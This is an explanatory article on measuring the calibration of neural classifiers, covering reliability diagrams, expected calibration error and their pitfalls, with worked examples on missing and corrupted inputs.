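# Calibration of neural classifiers when inputs are missing or corrupted: reliability diagrams, calibration error and their blind spots

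## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, or one of several diagnoses for a chest X-ray. Most neural classifiers also output a probability for each class, and calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier makes a thousand predictions with 80% confidence each, about 800 of them are right. Calibration matters when people act on the probability itself, as when a radiologist rereads every scan that the classifier labels with less than 90% confidence.

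The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1920 Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts grouped by their stated probability, which is reproduced in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% group, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. A single forecast can't be checked this way, because a "45% chance of rain" is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Only a long run of forecasts can show a mismatch, and the same is true of a classifier's predictions.

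### From input to confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into K probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.844. With two classes, one logit, z, is enough, and the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

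Softmax turns any three numbers into positive numbers that sum to one, so this arithmetic alone doesn't make 0.844 a frequency. We have to test the classifier on labelled data to find out whether inputs with a confidence of 0.844 belong to the predicted class 84.4% of the time.

### Two classes, then more

Take two classes, positive and negative, and let f(X) be the probability that the classifier assigns to the positive class for an input X with true label Y. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value s between 0 and 1,

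P(Y = positive | f(X) = s) = s.

In words: gather all the inputs that receive the value s, and the share of positives among them is s.

With three or more classes, calibration can be defined for the predicted class only, for each class separately, or for the whole vector of probabilities. Top-label calibration requires P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the predicted class and P̂ is its confidence. Classwise calibration applies the two-class definition to each class in turn, so that among all inputs that receive probability s for class k, a share s belongs to class k. Full calibration requires that among all inputs with the same vector of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. It is also called joint, canonical or strong calibration (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025).

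A classifier can satisfy the weakest version, top-label calibration, and still fail the strongest, full calibration. Suppose it outputs the same vector for each of 100 chest X-rays, with 0.6 for "clear", 0.3 for "viral pneumonia" and 0.1 for "bacterial pneumonia". Of the 100 patients, 60 are clear, 10 have viral pneumonia and 30 have bacterial pneumonia. Top-label calibration holds because the classifier predicts "clear" with confidence 0.6 and is right 60 times. Classwise and full calibration both fail because bacterial pneumonia is three times as common as the output implies, which a doctor deciding about antibiotics would want to know.

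Checking each class separately would catch that error, but it doesn't catch everything. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) construct a classifier with six equally frequent outputs. Each row below is one output, and each cell gives the reported probability of a class, then its true frequency:

| Output | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
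| A | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| E | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| F | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the six accuracies average 0.6, so the classifier passes the top-label test. For the first class, the two rows with a reported probability of 0.1 have true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.0, which average 0.1. The averages also match for every other class and reported value, so the classifier passes the classwise test too, although all six rows contain wrong probabilities.

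Full calibration implies the other two versions, but classwise calibration doesn't guarantee top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give a rare case with 40 inputs where the predictions are classwise calibrated, but only 7 of the 20 made with a confidence of 0.4 are right.

Many papers call the condition given above "top-label calibration" or "confidence calibration". Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, reserve "top-label" for a stricter condition, in which accuracy must match confidence separately for each predicted class. Their argument is about whether a patient can use the reported confidence. A classifier might predict disease 1 for half of patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. If the first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right, the average accuracy is 60% and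 the usual condition holds, but 0.6 is not a meaningful confidence for any patient. This criticism seems right, and the usual condition remains in use mostly because it is easy to check.

Full calibration is very hard to check when there are many classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to distinguish a fully calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes. So a claim that a network with hundreds of classes "is calibrated" nearly always means top-label calibration.

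### Calibrated and accurate are different things

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A classifier that ignores its input and assigns every patient a 0.1 probability of having the disease is calibrated, because 10% of the patients who receive that probability are ill, but it can't help identify them. Conversely, a two-class classifier that always picks the right class with a confidence of 0.6 has perfect accuracy but poor calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes accuracy and calibration as "essentially orthogonal".

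Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove a general version of the first example. They show that a classifier is fully calibrated if it sorts inputs into groups by any rule and reports, for each input, the class frequencies of its group. With a single group, the classifier always reports the base rate. If each group holds only identical inputs, the classifier is the best possible one. Losing information therefore doesn't by itself destroy calibration. A classifier deprived of half its measurements can stay calibrated if its probabilities become suitably vaguer.

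Overconfidence means confidence above the observed accuracy. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on those inputs. Underconfidence means confidence below the observed accuracy. The classifier above, which is always right at a confidence of 0.6, is underconfident by 40 points. A classifier can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

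### Two scores and one repair

Researchers often judge probabilities with a score computed prediction by prediction. Let yₖ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the truth, and log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

Brier score = (p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p_K − y_K)²

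log loss = −log p_true

Both scores are averaged over a test set, and lower is better. In this form the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, though many papers halve it. For the earlier output of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.17 if class 1 is the true class. If class 3 is, they rise to 1.64 and 3.17. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single example whose true class is given a probability of zero makes the average infinite.

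Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best possible score on average. They measure accuracy and calibration together, so a low value alone doesn't show good calibration, but one can split the Brier score into parts to measure calibration separately.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for a network whose confidence is too high or too low across the board. It divides every logit by one positive constant T, the temperature, before softmax:

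pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

With T = 2, the confidence in the running example falls from 0.844 to 0.629, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.980. One chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also trace the method to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

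They also show that if the held-out data contain no misclassified examples, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit drives every confidence towards 1. A small held-out set can contain no errors by chance, so this problem is likely to arise when fitting a separate temperature for a rare kind of incomplete record.

### Neural networks since 2017

Meteorologists and statisticians had studied calibration for decades before it became a topic in deep learning. The current literature on neural networks starts with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Work from 2005 had found small neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, but when Guo and colleagues tested much deeper networks on images and documents, most were noticeably miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence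 and accuracy. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced this error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Guo and colleagues also suggested an explanation, though they did not claim to have shown causation. Training minimises log loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence on them. That extra confidence carries over to new inputs, where the network is less often right.

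The general claim that modern networks are overconfident is out of date. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than those of 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a later generation was underconfident. On ImageNet, the standard test of photographs in a thousand classes, the ConvNeXt network reached 86.2% accuracy but was underconfident, with an expected calibration error of 9.4%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 1.6%.

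### Calibrated on which inputs?

Every definition above uses a probability P over some population of inputs and labels, so a network can gain or lose calibration when the population changes, even if its weights don't. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, and the guarantee for a fitted temperature holds only under that assumption.

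Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Of a hospital's predictions with confidence 0.80, suppose 80% are for complete records and 20% are for records missing a blood test. If the classifier is right on 85% of the complete records and 60% of the incomplete ones, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80, so at this confidence it is calibrated for the hospital. At a clinic where half of such predictions are for records missing the blood test, the same classifier's accuracy at this confidence would be 72.5%.

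A classifier's calibration needs to be tested separately on each other kind of data, because a good result on clean, complete data is evidence only about data of that kind. Hekler and colleagues applied recalibration to a network named EVA and tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs with five levels of severity. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling left the expected calibration error 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher than with no recalibration.

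### Missing inputs and corrupted inputs

A classifier's inputs can be missing or corrupted. When a value is missing, the system has a record of the gap, as when a humidity sensor with a flat battery sends nothing and the software logs the absence. A corrupted value is present but wrong, often with nothing to flag the error. For example, a humidity sensor with condensation on it keeps sending 97%, and the classifier receives that figure as if it were correct. Blur, pixelation and compression artefacts corrupt photographs in the same way.

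When values are missing, a designer can use the missingness pattern, the record of which parts of the input are present and which are absent, as an extra input to the classifier. The designer can also measure calibration separately for each pattern, though ten features already allow 1,024 patterns. When values are corrupted, there may be no such record, and the classifier has to detect the problem from the values themselves. If a program writes 0 wherever a blood pressure is missing and keeps no record of the change, it turns a missing value into a corrupted one.

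The reason values are missing also matters. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, which *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) expresses as formulas. Here M denotes the missingness pattern, X_obs the observed values and X_mis the missing ones.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the pattern of missing values does not depend on any of the data, that is, when P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M). *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of medical practice, gives the example of a laboratory assistant dropping a test tube, and adds that real missing values are rarely MCAR.

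Under missing at random (MAR), the pattern of missing values may depend only on observed values: P(M | X_obs, X_mis) = P(M | X_obs). For example, younger patients might have their blood pressure taken less often, while every record includes age. The name is misleading because the missing readings can differ systematically from the recorded ones. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that other observed variables must account for the whole difference.

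Values are missing not at random (MNAR) when whether they are missing depends on the values themselves, even after accounting for the observed values. Blood pressure readings are MNAR, for example, if patients with high blood pressure get headaches and skip the appointment where a nurse would have measured it. A temperature probe that cuts out above 80 °C is a more direct example, because a missing reading means the temperature was high.

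The scheme goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin, though *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that MCAR does not appear in it. Rubin was interested in estimating the parameters of a statistical model, not in classifiers. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) notes that his definitions refer to a single dataset, with no division into training and test data, and leave out the label Y. Both omissions matter for calibration. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack, so a missing result is itself evidence about the diagnosis. If a hospital then starts to order the test for everyone with chest pain, a missing result means something different, and probabilities that were calibrated under the old practice may no longer be. The data cannot, in general, show which mechanism is at work, and *Graphical Models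 for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that Rubin's version of MAR is untestable.

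## How is a reliability diagram drawn and read?

A reliability diagram plots a classifier's observed accuracy against its reported confidence. Hallenbeck's table of rain forecasts held the same information in rows of numbers. Drawing the diagram requires a labelled test set and five steps:

1. For each test input, record the classifier's confidence and whether its prediction was right (1) or wrong (0).
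2. Divide the range of possible confidences into intervals, called bins, and put each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy.
4. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.
5. Add the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and a histogram of the number of predictions in each bin.

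*Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a way of training calibrated networks, gives the usual formulas for the third step. For a bin B that holds n_B predictions, with confidence p̂ᵢ, predicted class ŷᵢ and true class yᵢ for prediction i,

conf(B) = (1/n_B) · Σ p̂ᵢ

acc(B) = (1/n_B) · Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

where both sums run over the predictions in B, and 1(·) equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

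The bins can have equal width, each covering the same range of confidence, or equal size, each holding the same number of predictions. Most papers use 10, 15 or 20 bins, but there is no consensus on their number or placement (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022, *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*). *UniJev* (2026) is typical of current practice. It uses 15 equal-width bins, draws accuracy as coloured bars instead of points, adds grey bars for each bin's share of the predictions, and leaves empty bins blank.

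In much of the statistical literature, the diagram describes a yes-or-no event such as rain, with the event's frequency on the vertical axis. The same methods apply to a classifier with many classes if we treat "the prediction is right" as the event and the classifier's confidence as its reported probability.

### Reading the points

Here are 1,000 predictions in three bins:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
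|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The first point lies on the diagonal, so predictions with a confidence of about 0.60 are right about 60% of the time. The other two lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident at those confidence levels. A point above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

The two overconfident points are equally far from the diagonal, but the one at 0.95 is arguably worse. A confidence of 0.95 implies 25 errors in 500 predictions, and the classifier made 50, twice as many. At 0.80, it made 75 errors where its confidence implied 60. Someone who skips manual checks when confidence is high should look at the error rate as well as the vertical gap.

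Half of these 1,000 predictions are for incomplete inputs. Each point averages over complete and incomplete inputs, so the diagram can't show whether the classifier does worse on the incomplete ones.

Each point belongs at its bin's mean confidence, which can differ a lot from the bin's centre. Kängsepp and colleagues give an example with a bin from 0 to 0.1 in which the mean confidence is 0.02 and the observed frequency is 0.08. The true gap is 0.06, but it would look like 0.03 if measured from the bin's centre at 0.05. A plain bar chart doesn't show the mean confidence either, so a calibrated classifier with a mean of 0.08 in that bin would produce an identical bar. They propose tilting the top of each bar at 45 degrees, parallel to the diagonal, so that its vertical distance from the diagonal equals the gap everywhere in the bin.

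### How far chance can move a point

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier produces points off the diagonal, because each bin holds a finite number of predictions. If a bin holds ten predictions, each with an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 30% chance that exactly eight are right. There is a 12% chance that six or fewer are right, which would put the point at least 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

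For n calibrated predictions with confidence p, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For the three bins above, that gives:

| Mean confidence | Predictions | 95% range if calibrated | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.532–0.668 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.755–0.845 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.931–0.969 | 0.90 |

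The point at 0.95 is far outside its range, so chance is a very poor explanation, but the point at 0.80 is barely outside its range. With 30 predictions in that bin instead of 300, the range would run from 0.66 to 0.94, and an accuracy of 0.75 would be unremarkable.

Consistency bars show the range of accuracies expected in each bin if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced a way to compute them by resampling. In outline, a program keeps the reported confidences but replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, so that a prediction with confidence 0.83 is correct with probability 0.83. It recomputes the accuracy in each bin, repeats the simulation many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Joining the ranges across all confidences gives a consistency band.

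A bootstrap interval uses the actual outcomes instead. The program samples 1,000 predictions from the original 1,000 with replacement, redraws the diagram, and repeats the process. The spread of the redrawn points shows how precisely the data determine the accuracy. For the bin at 0.95, the interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.93, which excludes 0.95. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) distinguish a consistency band, which surrounds the diagonal and shows how much a calibrated classifier's diagram would vary, from a confidence band, which surrounds the estimated curve and indicates where the true curve may lie.

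For either kind, the usual 95% applies to one bin at a time. If a calibrated classifier has 15 bins, the chance that at least one point falls outside its consistency bar is about 54%, so a single stray point is weak evidence of miscalibration. Both kinds also assume that the predictions are independent, or at least exchangeable, as Dimitriadis and colleagues warn about their own bands. A test set that contains the same photograph at five levels of blur violates this assumption, so its bands will probably be too narrow.

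### Missing and corrupted inputs change the counts

When inputs lose information, a classifier's confidence often changes, which moves predictions from one bin to another. Suppose the classifier above receives 1,000 inputs that lack a useful measurement, and the bin counts change from 200, 300 and 500 to 600, 300 and 100. If the mean confidence and accuracy in each bin stay the same, the three points don't move. But the classifier's overall accuracy falls from 79.5% to 67.5%, and its mean confidence goes from 4 percentage points above its accuracy to 2 points above.

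The number of predictions behind each plotted point also changes. In the top bin, the consistency bar extends 1.9 percentage points either side of 0.95 with 500 predictions, and 4.3 percentage points with 100. An accuracy of 0.92 therefore shows clear overconfidence in the first diagram but could be due to chance in the second.

The histogram also helps distinguish two responses to degraded inputs. If confidence falls as much as accuracy, the histogram shifts left and the points stay near the diagonal. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, the histogram barely changes and the points drop. Real cases can mix the two, and the inputs predicted with confidence near 0.80 may be quite different in the clean and noisy conditions. It therefore makes sense to print the counts for both conditions, with the same bins and scale.

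Some papers leave out bins that contain few samples. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, omits bins with fewer than 10 samples, and omits one competing method because its confidences all fall into one or two bins. Leaving out sparse bins reduces noise, but when inputs are degraded, the sparse bins may be the high-confidence ones, where errors are most likely to go unchecked. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) overlays two histograms, one for correct predictions and one for incorrect ones, so that readers can see how many errors were made with high confidence.

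### CORP diagrams: let the data choose the bins

The choice of bin edges alone can change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. The 10-bin diagram has a sharp upward spike that looks like a property of the forecasts. Putting an equal number of forecasts in each bin doesn't reliably solve the problem, typically because many forecasts share the same value at a bin edge.

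Their alternative, which they named CORP, removes the choice. It assumes that accuracy never decreases as confidence rises, and finds the non-decreasing curve that fits the outcomes best. This is isotonic regression, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm carries it out:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence and treat each as a block of its own, with an accuracy of 0 or 1.
2. Wherever a block has a lower accuracy than the block to its left, merge the two and give the merged block their average accuracy, weighted by size.
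3. Repeat until accuracy never falls from left to right.

Here is an example with eight predictions:

| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted accuracy | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The correct prediction at 0.60 comes before an error at 0.65, so the two merge into a block with accuracy 1/2. The next prediction, at 0.70, has accuracy 0. This is below 1/2, so it joins the block and lowers the block's accuracy to 1/3. Similarly, the error at 0.90 merges first with the prediction at 0.85 and then with the one at 0.80.

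Each block is a bin whose edges the algorithm has chosen, and it appears on the diagram as a horizontal segment. Within a long segment, differences in confidence don't correspond to any detectable difference in accuracy. One example is a forecasting system for Niamey run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It rained after 12.5% of the system's forecasts between 17% and 38%, and after 48.1% of those between 40% and 81%. Rain was therefore about as likely after a forecast of 45% as after one of 80%.

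Two analysts with the same data will always draw the same CORP diagram. The diagram also converges to the true curve as the data grow, which a diagram with a fixed number of bins generally doesn't. In simulations with 128 to 8,192 predictions, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or equal-size bins whose number grew with the sample. When the true curve was nearly flat, however, a very small number of bins did slightly better. The same fit also splits the Brier score into parts.

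CORP's main limitation is its assumption that the true curve never falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this assumption natural, because practitioners routinely dismiss a falling curve as an artefact. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, but less safe for a classifier with faulty inputs. Suppose a program replaces every missing value with 0, and these zeros lead a network to report a confidence of 0.99 when it is right only 70% of the time. An equal number of predictions, made on complete inputs, have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 90% of the time. The true curve falls from 0.90 to 0.70, but CORP merges the two groups and draws a flat line at 0.80. The calibrated group now looks overconfident by 10 points, and the other group's overconfidence shrinks from 29 points to 19. An ordinary binned diagram is worth drawing as well when this kind of failure is possible.

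A point inside its consistency bar shows only that the data don't rule out calibration, perhaps because there are too few of them. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) instead constructs confidence bands around the estimated curve, which are valid for finite samples under the same assumption that the true curve is non-decreasing. If the whole band stays close to the diagonal, this is evidence that the classifier is close to calibrated.

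### Kernel-smoothed diagrams

A binned diagram gives a prediction full weight in its own bin and none in the next, so a tiny change in confidence can move a prediction across an edge and shift two points. Kernel smoothing replaces the edges with weights that fade gradually. At each confidence t, the height of the curve is a weighted average of all the outcomes yᵢ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

μ̂(t) = Σ K(t, p̂ᵢ) · yᵢ / Σ K(t, p̂ᵢ)

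The weight K is usually a bell curve centred on t, and its standard deviation σ, the bandwidth, controls the smoothing. When we estimate the accuracy at 0.80 with σ = 0.05, a prediction with confidence 0.85 counts about 61% as much as one at 0.80, and one at 0.90 counts about 14% as much.

Choosing a bandwidth is the same kind of problem as choosing a number of bins. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) sets the bandwidth σ automatically. Its measure of calibration error never increases as σ grows, so there is exactly one σ at which the measured error equals σ, and the software searches for it. The method also reflects the bell curve at 0 and 1, which reduces the bias near the ends of the scale. It draws the line thicker where there are more predictions and adds a shaded band computed by bootstrap resampling. It doesn't assume that the curve rises, and one demonstration uses 1,000 simulated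 predictions whose true curve goes both up and down.

Some papers don't use the automatic bandwidth. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* fixes it at 0.05, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1 and reports that the smoothed diagram mostly agrees with the binned one. The choice matters most when confidences cluster. Suppose a classifier always reports 0.5 and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Every outcome has the same confidence, so the smoothed curve is a horizontal line at 0.5, which meets the diagonal only at 0.5. Błasiok and Nakkiran show that the average distance between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the smoothed density of predictions, is about 0.8 times the bandwidth σ. This gives 0.04 when σ is 0.05, though the true error is zero. Their numerical measure avoids this by smoothing the differences between outcome and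 confidence instead of the outcomes.

Smoothing is also unnecessary when a system reports only a few distinct values. Finnish forecasters, for example, give the chance of rain in multiples of 10%, and Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend using those values as the bins. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that recalibration methods were harder to compare on smoothed diagrams because the diagrams don't show sharpness, roughly how informative the predictions are. Memory limits also restricted the plot to a sample of 5,000 predictions.

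### Cumulative-difference plots

A third alternative uses neither bins nor a bandwidth. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, proposed it, and Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, developed the theory further. Sort the n predictions by confidence, subtract each confidence Sⱼ from its outcome Rⱼ, and keep a running total:

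Cₖ = (1/n) · [(R₁ − S₁) + … + (Rₖ − Sₖ)]

The plot shows Cₖ against k/n, the fraction of predictions included so far. The slope of the straight line joining any two points on the plot is the average of accuracy minus confidence for the predictions between them. The plot is flat where the classifier is calibrated, falls where it is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident.

Ignoring chance fluctuations, the graph for the table of 1,000 predictions starts at 0 and stays flat over the first fifth of the horizontal axis. It then falls to −0.015 halfway along, a slope of −0.015/0.3 = −0.05, and continues at the same slope to −0.040 at the right-hand edge. The graph also shows the bin counts, because a bin with half the predictions takes up half the width. The final height is the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence, 0.795 − 0.835 = −0.040.

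If the classifier is calibrated, the variance of Cₖ from chance alone is the sum of Sⱼ(1 − Sⱼ) over the first k predictions, divided by n². For the data in the table, the final height would then have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the actual height of −0.040 is more than three and a half standard deviations below zero.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues applied the cumulative plot to ResNet18, an older image network, and the 1,281,167 photographs in ImageNet's training set. A third of the predictions had a confidence of at least 0.97, and the plot showed that these were well calibrated. On an ordinary reliability diagram, they occupy the last 3% of the horizontal axis, where the pattern is hard to see even with 1,024 bins. Because ResNet18 was trained on these photographs, the result demonstrates the plot but provides little evidence about the network's calibration on new ones.

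The main drawback is that the plot takes practice to read. Only the slope matters, so a flat stretch at −0.03 indicates good calibration even though it lies well below zero. Over short stretches the slope is mostly noise, so the reader must judge how long a stretch to trust, which brings back some of the trade-off in choosing a bin width. Predictions with identical confidence also have no natural order. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues order them at random, so the slope within such a group is meaningless, although the slope across the whole group is correct.

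The horizontal axis of a cumulative plot shows rank instead of confidence, so the same position can correspond to different confidences for complete and incomplete inputs. The halfway mark, for example, might correspond to a confidence of 0.90 for complete inputs and 0.65 for incomplete ones. Both plots therefore need confidence values marked along their axes so that readers can compare them at the same confidence.

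## How is expected calibration error computed, and how much does the binning change it?

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, where each bin counts in proportion to the number of predictions it holds:

ECE = Σ (n_B / n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

The sum runs over the bins, n_B is the number of predictions in bin B, and n is the total. For the earlier table of 1,000 predictions in three bins,

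ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.04

So confidence and accuracy differ by 4 percentage points on average. The absolute value discards the sign of each gap, so ECE doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Many papers square the gaps, average them and take the square root. This root-mean-square version gives large gaps more weight and comes to 0.045 for the same table. It is never smaller than the ordinary ECE for the same bins, so the two shouldn't be compared.

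ECE estimates the true calibration error, which we can't observe directly. With unlimited data, we could compute that error without bins by finding the accuracy at every exact confidence p and averaging the gaps between accuracy and confidence. In a real test set, hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so we have to group them. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that grouping introduces two errors. Opposite gaps inside a bin can cancel, which makes the ECE too low, and each bin's accuracy comes from a limited sample, which tends to make it too high.

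### Wide bins hide error

Suppose a classifier makes 500 predictions with confidence 0.6 and 500 with confidence 0.9, and 75% of each group are right. The classifier is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second, by 15 points each. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.15. With a single bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0.

Merging bins can never raise the ECE. Let two bins hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the predictions, with signed gaps g₁ and g₂. They contribute w₁|g₁| + w₂|g₂| to the ECE when separate and |w₁g₁ + w₂g₂| when merged. The merged contribution can't be larger, because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The two are equal when the gaps have the same sign or one of them is zero, which is why merging all three bins of the earlier table still gives 0.04.

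Going from 15 equal-width bins to 30 splits each bin in half, so it can only raise the ECE or leave it unchanged. Going from 10 to 15 can raise or lower it, because the new edges cut across the old bins.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning never raises the population error, but it can hide a large one. For any choice of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Inside every bin, the classifier's probability is far too low half the time and far too high the other half, so the errors cancel when averaged.

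Real accuracy curves seldom vary that sharply, but milder cases are plausible. With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. If confidences are spread evenly across it and the accuracy is 0.967 throughout, the bin's measured gap is zero, although the average absolute gap at the individual confidences is about 0.017.

Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden calibration error in VGG16, an image network, on ImageNet. They recalibrated it on 20,000 photographs, used 5,000 more to set equal-count bins, and measured the root-mean-square error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that earlier papers had underestimated calibration error. This is plausible, but the increase alone doesn't prove there was hidden error, because finer bins hold fewer predictions, which also raises the estimate.

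### Small samples create error

Take a bin of n predictions, all with confidence p and perfectly calibrated. As with consistency bars, the observed accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Some samples land above p and some below, and ECE counts both as error. For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation:

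expected gap ≈ √(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.8, this is about 0.07 with 20 predictions and 0.014 with 500, though the true gap is zero in both cases.

Averaging over many bins doesn't remove this error, because every bin contributes a positive amount. The next table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are all close to 0.8, with an equal number of predictions in each bin:

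| Predictions | 1 bin | 5 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| 7,500 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

The error grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the squared version of binned ECE is also biased, though the bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

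### Comparing a common missingness pattern with a rare one

The two rows of the table could describe records from one hospital, 7,500 of them complete and 300 missing a blood test. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on both groups. With 15 bins for each group, the ECE would still average about 0.014 for the complete records and 0.071 for the incomplete ones. An analyst might well conclude, wrongly, that calibration is five times worse when the blood test is missing.

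ECE can even be lower on the records where the classifier is worse calibrated. If it is overconfident by 5 points on the complete records and still perfectly calibrated on the incomplete ones, its expected ECE is 0.050 on the complete records and 0.071 on the incomplete ones.

One remedy is to compare samples of equal size. The analyst repeatedly draws 300 complete records at random, computes the ECE of each sample and averages the results. In the example, the overconfident complete records now average about 0.087, correctly higher than the 0.071 for the calibrated incomplete ones. But the gap is small, and with a single set of 300 incomplete records, chance could easily reverse the order.

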